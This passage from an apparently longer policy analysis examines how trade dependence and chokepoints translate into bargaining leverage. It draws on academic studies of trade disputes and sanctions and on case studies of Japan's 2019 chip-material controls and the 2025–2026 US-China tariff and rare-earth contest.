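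For example, suppose A supplies 60 percent of B's imports of a chemical and B supplies 10 percent of A's, a difference of 50 percentage points. If the trade elasticity is 2, the chemical contributes 0.5/2 = 0.25 to A's power. With an elasticity of 5, it contributes only 0.1, even though the trade is the same.

This measure is closely related to the cut-off formula. Liu and Yang (2024) define the trade elasticity as σ − 1 in an earlier draft of *International Power*, so each share counts in proportion to s/(σ − 1). The logarithm of the cut-off formula gives almost the same value when s is small. The two differ by about 5 percent at a 10 percent share, but at 95 percent Liu and Yang's weighting gives less than a third of the loss. It gives a rise from 85 to 95 percent the same weight as a rise from 5 to 15, so it misses how steeply the loss increases at high shares.

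Liu and Yang compare this measure with 19 million events between pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021. The events include offers to meet, appeals for economic cooperation, and military threats, and most have nothing to do with trade. When power within a pair rises by one standard deviation, engagement in the following year rises by 38.4 percent on average, or 18.8 percent at the median. They compare the same two countries at different times, so lasting differences such as distance cannot explain the increase.

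Trade might also change because relations had already changed, so Liu and Yang predict each country's power from what its partner imported before 2000 and from how the country's exports to the rest of the world later grew. The predicted changes in power also lead to more engagement. The effect is stronger for goods that are hard to replace, which supports the idea that substitutes matter. In the earlier draft, Liu and Yang find that engagement responds much more to a country's imports from its partner than to its exports to that partner.

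But more negotiation does not mean more concessions. A country that gives way may produce fewer recorded events than one that refuses and spends a year arguing, and a military threat also counts as engagement. Liu and Yang say they cannot assess the outcomes, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the talks. Their study shows that governments pay attention to dependence, but it provides no evidence on how often the less dependent side gets what it wants.

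Bhattathiripad and Veetil simulated trade cut-offs between 3,160 pairs of economies. In the median pair, one side would lose more than four times as large a share of its economy as the other. The ratio is at least ten to one in nearly three pairs in ten, and only one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States comes out stronger than China despite its large trade deficit. Across many statistical tests, adding the trade balance typically explains only about a thousandth more of the variation in power.

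These results are good evidence against judging leverage by trade deficits, but they are weaker evidence about substitutes because, in the model, buyers of shirts and buyers of lithography machines can replace the same fraction of their lost trade.

### How leverage wears out

A buyer that loses a supplier can use its stocks while it looks for another. A chipmaker must then requalify its process by testing the new supplier's material on the production line, often for months, because tiny impurities can ruin wafers. If no other supplier exists, someone has to build a plant first.

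Suppose a cut-off would cost a chipmaker 10 a month once its stocks ran out. If it has three months' stock and needs twelve months to requalify another supplier, it loses 90. With six months' stock, it loses 60. If it has six months' stock and is already halfway through requalifying another supplier, it loses nothing. Its annual purchases, and therefore its trade stake, might be the same in all three cases.

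Buyers often prepare before anyone threatens them. Liu and Yang studied close elections that changed a country's government and its foreign relations. When relations with a trading partner worsened by one standard deviation, the partner's power over the country rose from the median to the 85th percentile in the following years. This was mostly because the partner imported less from the country, which reduced the partner's own dependence.

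Russia took similar precautions after the sanctions that followed its seizure of Crimea in 2014, and built its own system for messages between banks. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 percent to 84 percent, and that its financial power over Russia roughly halved. Given their elasticities, the smaller share alone would have reduced that power by about a third. The rest of the decline came from Russia spending less on foreign finance altogether.

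The Russian figures are also doubtful. Other versions of the data give different levels, and one shows only a slight decline. The paper's appendix calls the evidence inconclusive, but its authors' article for general readers omits this warning and says that Russia's preparations help explain why the sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect.

### Japan's controls on chip materials

The dispute between Japan and South Korea that began in 2019 shows how quickly buyers can replace some materials and how slowly they replace others. In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. In July 2019 it began to require individual export licences for three materials sold to South Korea: photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography;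 high-purity hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, used in flexible screens. Japan cited security concerns and denied that it was retaliating, though the timing suggested otherwise.

South Korea bought only a few hundred million dollars' worth of these materials from Japan each year, while its chip exports were worth more than $100 billion. Japan soon began to approve some shipments, and Korean chipmakers kept their factories running. But the companies could no longer count on getting a licence, and the South Korean government funded a large programme to develop other sources.

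By 2022 the value of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan had fallen by almost nine-tenths from its 2018 level, as Korean firms learned to purify more of it themselves. Customs figures do not separate the purest grades, so they may overstate how far those firms had replaced Japan in the most demanding steps. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell only from about 93 percent to about 77 percent, and some of the replacement came from a Belgian joint venture of a Japanese company. If σ were 3, losing Japan would have multiplied the cost of imported photoresists by about 3.8 before the dispute and by 2.1 in 2022, so Japan would have lost much of its leverage but could still have done serious damage.

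For more than three years, neither government gave up its main position. South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization and threatened to end an agreement on sharing military intelligence, but suspended that threat in November 2019. The two governments settled in March 2023, under a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who wanted better relations with Japan. He announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the victims with donations from Korean companies, so the Japanese companies did not have to pay. Japan lifted the controls on the three materials, and South Korea withdrew its complaint. Each country later put the other back on its list of trusted trading partners.

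South Korea therefore made the larger concession, after an election had changed its government and when the controls were hurting it much less than they had at first. If the controls had been the main cause, South Korea would probably have conceded in 2019, when it had the fewest alternatives. Its remaining dependence on Japanese photoresists may have made a settlement more attractive, but the change of president explains the timing better. Meanwhile, Japanese producers of hydrogen fluoride had lost much of an important market to competitors who no longer needed them.

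### What makes a chokepoint last

An article in IP Quarterly argues that China could use its threat to withhold critical minerals only once, because buyers would then pay other suppliers a premium. South Korea's experience with hydrogen fluoride fits this argument, but its experience with photoresists does not. The chemistry of hydrogen fluoride was well known and the main task was to make it purer, whereas the best photoresists depend on secret recipes that producers adjust over years of working with chipmakers and the makers of lithography machines. By the time a newcomer can match last year's product, its customers may need a better one. Chinese engineers trying to build their own advanced lithography machines face the same problem.

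A small market can also protect a chokepoint, since a private company may never earn back the cost of a new plant. But this protection is weak once a government gets involved. The cheaper the plant, the more easily a state can pay for it as insurance.

The supplier's price also affects its bargaining power. In an appendix, Clayton and colleagues consider a hegemon that sells an input costing 1 to make and uses its power to get political concessions. Under one set of assumptions, it would charge 2 if it cared only about money. The best price falls to 1 if the hegemon values each concession exactly as much as the target dislikes making it, and to about 0.67, below the cost of production, if it values each concession twice as much. A low price makes the buyer better off with the input than without it, so the hegemon can demand more political concessions. This agrees with Wagner's argument that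 a country has to give up money to get influence. Low prices also discourage others from building competing plants.

Large demands backfire in the simplest version of the model, where the hegemon would take everything that foreign banks gain from its services. Foreign governments expect this and ban the services beforehand, so the hegemon gets nothing. It does better if it can commit to taking only a small part of the gain, because foreign governments then let their banks keep buying.

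A buyer deciding whether to build a substitute has to compare its cost with the cost of giving way to demands. Suppose an alternative supply would cost 100 to build and would be useful for ten years. Building it is worthwhile if giving way would cost 15 a year, or 150 in total, but not if it would cost 5 a year and the buyer believes the demands will stay that small. A government that wants to use a chokepoint for many years therefore has to ask for much less than the buyer would pay to avoid an immediate cut-off.

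## Who conceded in past trade disputes and sanctions

Liu and Yang showed that governments deal more with countries they depend on, but not that they make concessions to those countries. Evidence of concessions has to come from disputes in which one side demanded something and threatened to penalize the other for refusing. Trade disputes provide the best evidence because outsiders can usually see what the stronger side demanded and whether it got it.

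### American threats under Section 301

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government act against foreign practices that restrict American commerce. A company or industry usually starts a case by petitioning the US Trade Representative, who investigates and then negotiates with the foreign government. If the talks fail, the United States can retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on that country's exports.

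Elliott and Bayard (1994), in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, assessed 72 of these cases and counted about half as successes, meaning that the United States got at least part of what it had asked for. Elliott and Richardson (1997), in *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions*, added 15 cases and sorted all 87 by outcome. In the 45 successes, the target settled some of the issues 34 times and nearly all of them 11 times. Of the 42 failures, 12 produced no agreement and 30 produced one that the target never carried out or later reversed.

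Elliott and Richardson measured a target's dependence by its exports to the United States as a share of its gross national product. The table shows how many cases succeeded at each level of dependence. Border barriers are tariffs and quotas on goods, and other practices include subsidies, domestic regulations and weak protection of patents.

| Exports to the US as a share of national product | Border barriers | Other practices | All cases |
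|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 13 of 15 |
| 3–10% | 11 of 13 | 12 of 29 | 23 of 42 |
| Under 3% | 4 of 9 | 5 of 21 | 9 of 30 |

The average target's exports to the United States were worth 6.5 percent of its national product. In the statistical model, a target one standard deviation above that, at about 13 percent, was about 13 percentage points more likely to give way. The type of practice mattered more. A case about a border barrier was about 44 percentage points more likely to succeed than a case about anything else. Few people dispute what a quota is or whether a government has lifted it, while a change in domestic regulation is harder to define and check. A safety requirement for AI models would be more like a domestic regulation than a quota.

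Each additional $10 billion in the American trade deficit with a country also raised the chance of success by about 12 points. This seems to conflict with Bhattathiripad and Veetil's finding that trade balances are almost useless as a measure of power. Elliott and Richardson see little economic reason for the effect, and treat the deficit as a crude measure of reciprocity that politicians and negotiators care about. Another possible explanation is that a country with a large surplus buys few American goods it could tax in retaliation.

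The value of the trade in dispute made no detectable difference to whether a case succeeded. Explicit public threats, such as a published list of goods that the United States would tax, didn't either. About half the cases succeeded with or without such a threat, and Elliott and Richardson suspect that some threats only stiffened the target's resistance.

These results have two weaknesses. The measure of dependence ignores alternatives, so a country that could easily sell its goods elsewhere looks as dependent as one that could not. And when Elliott and Richardson tried to predict all four outcomes instead of just success or failure, dependence was no longer a statistically significant predictor.

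Kherallah and Beghin (1996), in *U.S. International Arm-Twisting*, studied 83 cases from 1975 to 1992 and asked separately whether the United States and the target government stood firm. Both stood firm in 17 cases, which ended in American retaliation. Only the target backed down in 22 cases, only the United States in 18, and both gave some ground in 26. The United States was less likely to stand firm the more its exporters depended on the target's market. This fits the theory, since retaliation could start a trade war that would hurt those exporters.

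But Kherallah and Beghin did not find that countries dependent on the American market were more willing to concede. Canada stood firm over softwood lumber in 1986 and beer in 1990, and four of its seven cases ended in retaliation. Most of the cases appear in both studies, so the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers classified outcomes and which other factors they controlled for. An effect that depends on such choices may be real, but it is unlikely to be very large.

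### Disputes in the GATT and the WTO

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed most world trade until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Under both, a country could complain that another had broken its promises to open its market, and could ask for permission to retaliate. Bown examined 174 such disputes from 1973 to 1998 in *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement*.

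Bown compared the accused country's imports of the disputed product from the complaining country in the year before the dispute with the same imports three years after it ended. He did not try to judge who had won. He allowed for growth in the accused country's economy, its other imports from the complaining country, and the complaining country's exports of the product to other countries.

Bown measured dependence as the share of the accused country's exports that went to the complaining country, which averaged 12 percent. Each additional percentage point was associated with 2.3 to 3.0 percent more growth in the disputed imports. If the share had been 30 percent instead of 12, the disputed imports would have ended up roughly 50 to 70 percent higher. The effect was about as strong when the complaining country was not the United States. It was less certain when Bown used the dollar value of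 the exports instead of the share, probably because a sum that is large for one country is small for another. He found only limited evidence that an official ruling against a country made it open its market further.

Bown's method avoids arguments about what counts as a success, but imports from a powerful complainant can rise without the market opening any further, because a government might satisfy the complainant by shifting purchases from a third country. On average, the disputed imports hardly grew, while the accused countries' other imports from the same partners grew by about a third. Dependence helps explain which disputes went better, but this does not show that complaints usually opened markets.

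### Concessions in trade agreements

Countries also make concessions in ordinary trade negotiations. Stiller's *Bargaining Power in a Globalized World* studied promises to open service industries in 61 trade agreements among 54 countries, signed between 1994 and 2009. A promise to open an industry fully scored 100, a partial opening usually 50, and no promise zero. After allowing for what both countries had already opened, a country whose economy was ten times the size of its partner's promised about 3 points less per industry than one whose economy was the same size as its partner's would have.

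Stiller expected this advantage to shrink when the larger country's companies relied on the smaller one for parts and services. He measured this reliance as the share of the country's export value that came from the partner's inputs. In 2008, for example, inputs from the European Union made up 3.4 percent of the value of American exports. Once the share passed about 4 percent, Stiller could no longer distinguish the larger country's advantage from zero.

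In Stiller's equation, the larger country still has about half its advantage at 4 percent and loses all of it only near 8 percent, where he has few cases. The decline is also not statistically significant in several of his checks, including one that adds each sector's share of employment. Reliance in the other direction had a clearer effect, with the larger country's advantage growing when the smaller one depended on its inputs. Both results support the idea that dependence matters separately from size. But a country that conceded on services may have gained on farm goods or patents, which Stiller did not measure.

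### Why sanctions success rates differ

Governments impose sanctions, which restrict trade, finance or aid, to change another government's policy, and they usually demand more than a lower tariff. The best-known collection of cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on two measures, how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. In the third edition (2007), 70 of 204 cases, or 34 percent, were successes.

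The success rate of sanctions varied with the demand, from 51 percent for modest policy changes to 21 percent for attempts to stop a military adventure. Successful sanctions also cost the target more. In the 1990 edition, they cost about 2.4 percent of its national product on average, compared with about 1 percent for failed ones.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the cases from the 1990 edition. He accepted only 5 of its 40 successes, which reduced the success rate from about 35 percent to 4 percent. Of the other 35, Pape argued that military force had decided 18, the target had never made the concession in 8, 6 were trade disputes, and 3 were too unclear to classify.

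Much of this disagreement is about what should count as a success. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war, so he gave them no credit when force might explain the result. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to an outcome alongside other pressure. Her standard is more useful to a government that plans to combine several kinds of pressure, but it requires researchers to judge how much each contributed. Leaving out trade disputes also removes demands that targets often find relatively easy to meet.

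The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset lists 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including many trade disputes and also threats that governments never carried out. Researchers using it find success rates from around a third or less to around a half, depending on whether they count negotiated settlements as successes. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which the economist Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues published in 2020, covers 729 sanctions from 1950 to 2016. Its success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell. Its figures may be too high because they rely largely on official statements, and governments have reason to exaggerate their successes.

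The success rate of sanctions therefore depends on the target country and the demand. A government that asks a friendly country to change a minor regulation has different odds from one that asks a rival to withdraw its army.

### Why adversaries concede less

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that a target's decision also depends on whether it expects further conflict with the country threatening it. In the earlier example, B would concede and lose 12 to avoid losing 40, but not if it expected to lose another 30 in later disputes because it had conceded.

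An ally has less reason to worry about this. Drezner tested his argument on the Hufbauer cases and found that adversaries conceded less than allies when sanctions cost both similar amounts. Yet governments are more willing to sanction adversaries than allies.

He also compared American pressure on the two Koreas. In the mid-1970s the United States threatened to withhold finance for a nuclear power station unless South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. South Korea dropped the plan in 1976. North Korea resisted the threat of sanctions in the early 1990s. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in return for promises of reactors and fuel oil.

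The Korean comparison is less convincing than the statistics, because South Korea relied on American troops for its defence and North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose. Drezner's argument is still a good reason to expect China to resist demands over chips more stubbornly than Japan or the Netherlands would, even at the same economic cost.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

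In early 2025 the United States threatened tariffs on Colombia because Colombia had turned away US military planes carrying deportees. Colombia gave way within a day and the tariffs never took effect, so a list of imposed tariffs would omit this successful threat.

*Constraining and supporting effects of the multilateral trading system on U.S. unilateralism* (Benavente, 2010) quotes Drezner's version of an argument from bargaining theory. Sanctions hurt both sides, so if both can see that the target will eventually give way, they do better to settle before sanctions are imposed. Governments therefore end up imposing sanctions mainly on targets that are unlikely to concede.

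Suppose governments threaten sanctions 100 times and 50 targets concede at once. The governments drop 20 of the remaining threats and carry out 30, and nine of those 30 targets then concede. Imposed sanctions succeed 30 percent of the time, but 59 percent of the threats lead to a concession.

Benavente's own study covers 127 Section 301 cases, 44 of them with threats of retaliation or actual sanctions. It fits this argument in one respect, which is that targets were more likely to settle early in a GATT or WTO dispute than after a panel had ruled. Benavente draws on the political scientist Eric Reinhardt, who suggested that uncertainty about the ruling encourages settlement. Once the panel has ruled, a government that was going to refuse anyway has no further reason to compromise.

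Selection can also make the effect of dependence look smaller than it is. If the most dependent countries give way before a formal dispute begins, the dependent countries left in the data are those with unusually strong reasons to refuse.

Missing cases can also make pressure look more effective than it is. Elliott and Richardson point out that governments avoid disputes they expect to lose, so the record leaves out threats that would probably have failed. They could not tell which omission mattered more. The success rate they found, about half, may also be a poor measure of American power. In lawsuits, the two sides tend to settle when both can see who will win, so the cases that continue tend to split fairly evenly, however strong plaintiffs are in general.

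### What companies tell investors

Researchers can find threats that nobody carried out by looking at what companies say about them. For *Geoeconomic Pressure* (2025), Clayton, Coppola and colleagues used large language models to read analysts' reports and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with investors. Columbia Business School puts the total at more than 800,000 documents from 2008 to 2025.

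Clayton and colleagues first selected documents that mentioned measures such as tariffs, sanctions or export controls. They then used the models to answer about 55 questions on each document, including which government was applying pressure, whether the measure was in force or only threatened, and how the company was responding. They checked the answers by comparing several models and many versions of the questions, and found considerable noise, though generally no more than in well-regarded surveys.

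Companies facing tariffs mostly changed their prices, while those facing export controls were more likely to invest in research. Chinese technology companies said American controls had hurt them. They also said they were buying some chips from Samsung and other Asian suppliers and developing their own replacements. Nvidia and ASML reported lost sales in China. Pflueger (2026), in *Discussion*, summarises the results of a later version similarly and adds that sanctions mainly lead companies to rearrange their supply chains.

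In their article for general readers, Clayton and colleagues say that Western companies largely reported complying with American demands to sell less technology to China. The Chinese companies that lost the technology looked for ways to manage without it. The Western companies' compliance is some evidence that a government can change a supplier's behaviour. But many of them were obeying export rules backed by legal penalties, which is different from voluntarily conceding to keep a customer or a market.

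The method also finds only some of what lists of sanctions leave out. Executives discuss threats that might affect their profits, but they may know nothing about a private warning to a foreign government. Their statements show how companies adjusted, not whether the targeted government changed its policy. An executive who tells investors the company is developing a substitute may be trying to reassure them.

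### How much dependence explains

Elliott and Richardson's model uses dependence, the trade balance and the type of barrier to classify Section 301 cases as successes or failures. It classifies 63 of the 87 cases correctly, while guessing "success" every time would be right in 45. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the model was fitted to the same cases it classified, and dependence was only one of its three factors.

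In Bown's data, an increase of one standard deviation in export share moved import growth by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If dependence were uncorrelated with the other factors, it would account for about 6 percent of the variation in outcomes. His fullest model, which includes separate allowances for the country, the industry and the kind of barrier, accounts for 38 percent. Some of the rest is noise, since imports rise and fall for many reasons. Better measures of what each country would have lost might also strengthen the result.

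Bown suspects that much of what his model leaves out is domestic politics, for which he had no good data. Kherallah and Beghin found that targets did not give in during election years and that strong unions made them more likely to refuse. The political scientist Ka Zeng looks instead at whether American industries unite behind a threat.

Credibility explains some of the outcomes that Elliott and Richardson's model rated unlikely. In 1995 the United States threatened prohibitive tariffs on Japanese luxury cars unless Japan opened its market for cars and car parts. The model gave the threat an 89 percent chance of success, but Elliott and Richardson classified the outcome as a failure. The tariffs would have broken American commitments under the new WTO rules, and when Japan refused to yield, the American negotiators accepted an agreement that achieved little. By contrast, the model gave a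 1988 complaint about Chile's patent law only a 29 percent chance of success, yet Chile passed a better law with only slight delays.

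## Tariffs against rare earths: the United States and China since 2025

In most Section 301 cases the United States faced a much smaller economy, so it looked like the stronger side by almost any measure. Its trade war with China is a better test because China had more trade at stake, while the United States depended on some Chinese goods it could not replace. At the start, the US Treasury Secretary and an economist made opposite forecasts within a day of each other.

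### Two forecasts from April 2025

On 8 April 2025, after China had matched a new American tariff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China had made a big mistake. Quartz quoted him comparing China to a poker player with a pair of twos. The Jerusalem Post reported him saying that the United States had little to lose from Chinese tariffs because it was "the deficit country" and exported only a fifth as much to China as China exported to it.

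His ratio was wrong, but not by enough to change the argument. American customs figures for 2024 show about $144 billion of goods exported to China and $439 billion imported from it, a ratio of about a third.

Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, made the opposite case in "Trade Wars Are Easy to Lose", published in *Foreign Affairs* on 9 April. Counting services as well as goods, he put American exports to China at $199 billion and imports at $463 billion, and he thought the gap favoured China. He argued that a country that loses export income can draw on savings, support demand at home or sell to someone else, while one that loses imports has to do without goods that it makes badly or not at all. His examples of such goods included ingredients for medicines, the cheap chips used in cars, and critical minerals.

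Posen put this in terms of escalation dominance, the ability to escalate a dispute in ways that hurt the opponent more than oneself at each step. He wrote that China had this advantage in the trade war, although the Trump administration believed the United States had it over any country with which it ran a trade deficit. Within two days, the state-run China Daily covered the essay in *Trade wars to cost US dearly, warns Peterson Institute researcher* (2025).

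Others disagreed with Posen. Time's *Why China Can't Win a Trade War* argued that the Communist Party's legitimacy rests on rising living standards, which a long trade war would threaten. Kyle Chan, in a blog post that Econlib quotes, thought neither side had escalation dominance, because both had already gone far beyond trade measures.

### From 10 percent to an embargo and back

The United States put an extra 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 and another 10 percent in March, citing China's role in the fentanyl trade. On 2 April President Trump announced a further 34 percent as part of new tariffs on nearly every country, and China matched it on 4 April. The United States then raised the 34 percent tariff to 84 percent and later to 125 percent, and China matched both increases. By 11 April, American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs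 on most American goods 125 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The President's Inbox Recap*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called these rates the equivalent of an embargo.

The trade economist Richard Baldwin argues in *When Trump Met Escalation Dominance* (2026) that shortages then forced the United States to retreat. Goods take a few weeks to cross the Pacific, so ships that had left before the tariffs kept arriving through April. On 22 April Bessent called the situation "unsustainable", according to the Claremont Review of Books. In early May arrivals at the Port of Los Angeles fell sharply, and the heads of large retail chains warned of empty shelves and higher prices. After talks in Geneva, the two governments each cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days on 12 May, which lowered American tariffs to 30 percent and Chinese tariffs to 10 percent.

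Counted from 1 April, both sides' tariffs went up by 10 points. Richard Baldwin describes the outcome as a one-sided American climbdown because he starts counting after the American announcement of 2 April and before the Chinese reply, so that the American tariff falls from 34 percent to 10 while the Chinese one rises from zero to 10. He has a stronger case when he says that the United States got no change in Chinese policy in return for giving up its much larger tariff, which is close to what Posen had predicted.

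The American tariffs kept Chinese consumer goods out without China having to withhold any. The United States was in effect cutting off its own supply, and its officials had underestimated the cost. Chinese factories were hurt too, but they had other customers. The United States had bought about 15 percent of China's exports in 2024. In 2025 Chinese exports to the United States fell by about a fifth, while China's total exports rose by more than 5 percent. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country imposing tariffs as one large customer among many has much less leverage than a country that is almost the only supplier of an input, such as refined rare earths.

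### Licences for seven metals

On 4 April 2025, the day it matched the 34 percent tariff, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot, which matters in car motors and missiles. Exporters had to apply case by case, whatever the buyer's country.

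The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, not counting finished magnets and products that contain them. That is less than 0.05 percent of what it spent on Chinese goods. But in May 2025 China's exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week because it had run out of the magnets. Ford's chief executive said in June that the company had had to shut down factories.

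On Wagner's argument, China had unused leverage because magnets were cheap. Competition among Chinese magnet makers meant that carmakers paid far less for magnets than they would have lost without them, so the Chinese government could demand concessions on top of the price.

China kept its licensing requirement after the Geneva truce. The joint statement covered Chinese retaliation against the United States, but China described the licences as a security policy that applied to everyone. American officials thought China had agreed to lift the requirement and accused it of breaking the agreement. In late May they restricted sales to China of chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts. After talks in London in June, China granted temporary licences to suppliers of the big American carmakers, and in early July the United States lifted its restrictions on the software.

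The exchange around the London talks was one of the clearest of the contest, though Richard Baldwin treats the talks as little more than a handshake and leaves out the software. Each side withheld something the other could not easily replace, then released some of it. This fits Chan's view better than Posen's. The two governments met again in Stockholm in July and extended the tariff truce to 10 November, but settled nothing on export controls.

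### The October controls and the Busan deal

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on equipment and technology for processing them. It also claimed authority over some foreign goods that contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese technology, much as the United States does with chips under its foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November.

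The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the tariff never took effect. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists each side's promises. China Briefing's *US-China relations in the Trump 2.0 era* (2025) compares that list with Chinese announcements, which confirmed all the American promises but only some of the Chinese ones. The table pairs each main concession with the pressure or offer that probably produced it.

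| Side | Concession | Probable reason | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Suspended the October controls for a year | Blacklist rule; threat of a 100% tariff | Strong |
| United States | Suspended the blacklist rule for a year | October controls | Strong: the two suspensions ran for the same year |
| Both | Suspended port fees on each other's ships for a year | The other side's fees | Strong |
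| United States | Cut the fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10% | Chinese promise to control fentanyl ingredients; rare-earth controls | Mixed |
| China | Resumed buying soybeans and dropped its March 2025 farm tariffs | Cut in the fentanyl tariff | Moderate |
| China | Suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The deal as a whole | Weak |
| China | Promised general licences for rare earths | The deal as a whole | Weak: China only partly carried it out |

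Several of these concessions only undid measures that were a few weeks old. Richard Baldwin suspects that both governments escalated before the summit to have something to give up there. The American blacklist rule is probably an exception, because it closed a loophole that let listed Chinese companies buy technology through subsidiaries. By suspending it, the United States gave up something it wanted for its own sake.

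The promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 was also a smaller concession than it appeared, because China had bought roughly that much in a normal year before it stopped.

Each side had accepted something it disliked since the start of 2025. Chinese goods faced an additional 20 percentage points in American tariffs, and American manufacturers needed Chinese licences for materials they had once bought freely.

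### Nexperia and the cheapest chips

The White House's list of promises included one to let the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, ship chips again. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts, many of which sell for a few cents. It made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain but packaged about 70 percent of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China.

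Wingtech was already on the American blacklist, so the September rule covered its subsidiary Nexperia. On 30 September the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. It said it feared the company's management was moving technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and a few days later a court in Amsterdam suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda cut production in North America, and European manufacturers warned they had only weeks of stock left.

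After Busan, China began to exempt some shipments from the ban, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. The halt in shipments was probably a major reason, since carmakers across Europe wanted the chips back. But the United States had by then suspended the rule that made Nexperia's Chinese ownership a problem, which gave the Dutch another reason to suspend the order. China didn't get everything it wanted, because the court's order against the chief executive stayed in force. The Chinese plant in Dongguan was also short of supplies, because Nexperia's European side had meanwhile stopped sending it wafers.

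Suppose a car contains 500 of these chips at 3 cents each, or $15 worth. If their price tripled, the car would cost $30 more to make. But if even one type of chip is missing, the manufacturer may be unable to finish the car, as with gallium and rare earths.

But Nexperia's chips were only a temporary chokepoint. Several other companies make similar parts, and carmakers mainly needed time, often months, to test and approve them. The chips are also cheap to stockpile. A company that makes a million cars a year could hold a year's supply for about $15 million, much less than it would lose in a few weeks of stopped production. China's halt worked because carmakers had not built up such stockpiles, and they now have a strong reason to do so.

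### The truce in 2026

China suspended the October controls in November 2025 but kept the April licensing requirement for seven rare earths. According to China Briefing, 40 percent of respondents to a survey of European companies in China, published that December, said licences were taking longer than the 45 days Chinese rules allow. Bessent said in May 2026 that China's performance on critical minerals had been "satisfactory, but not excellent". The White House had been too optimistic in describing the promised general licences as the "de facto removal" of China's controls.

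On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, which removed the 20 points of tariffs remaining after Busan. The government immediately imposed a temporary 10 percent tariff and began new Section 301 investigations. In July it replaced the temporary tariff with a 12.5 percent tariff over forced labour, and in August it was reportedly planning another 7.5 percent, which would bring the total back to 20. China objected, but its commerce ministry had indicated in May that it would tolerate new tariffs if they did not exceed the Busan level.

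Trump visited Beijing in May and Xi visited Washington in September. Between the visits, both governments resumed smaller measures against each other. In June the Pentagon named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD among companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. China responded by barring its exporters from selling goods with military uses to ten American companies, including USA Rare Earth, which is trying to build an American supply of magnets. In August China stopped exports of drones and drone parts to the United States after further American import bans.

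On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of the October controls was due to end, China's commerce ministry extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). The suspension never covered the April licensing rules, which remain in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). China later extended its separate suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

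Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the United States had moved to tighten its restrictions on AI chips. They announced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought China needed to stop the escalation of American export controls and that reimposing its own rare-earth controls would wreck the truce. China threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension of its export controls on gallium and the other minerals a few days later.

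By then China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026. It had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. China's hold over rare earths had won it relief from the highest tariffs but had not stopped the United States from tightening chip controls again.

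### Markets, prices and courts

Financial markets are the obvious alternative to shortages as an explanation for the American retreat in April 2025, when shares fell and the government's borrowing costs jumped. On 9 April Trump paused most of the new tariffs on countries other than China. Bessent had denied the day before that falling markets were behind the negotiations, and Naked Capitalism's *Trump Tariff Climbdown* (2025) quotes an Axios report that officials also hoped to isolate China. Whatever the reason for the pause, Trump raised the tariff on China the same day, so the market panic does not explain the retreat at Geneva a month later.

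American shares had recovered their losses from the April tariffs by 2 May, ten days before the Geneva deal. Investors were partly betting on a deal, so the recovery does not rule out market pressure. In October, new threats again shook markets (Sedensky 2025), but shares had reached a record high by 24 October, six days before the Busan meeting.

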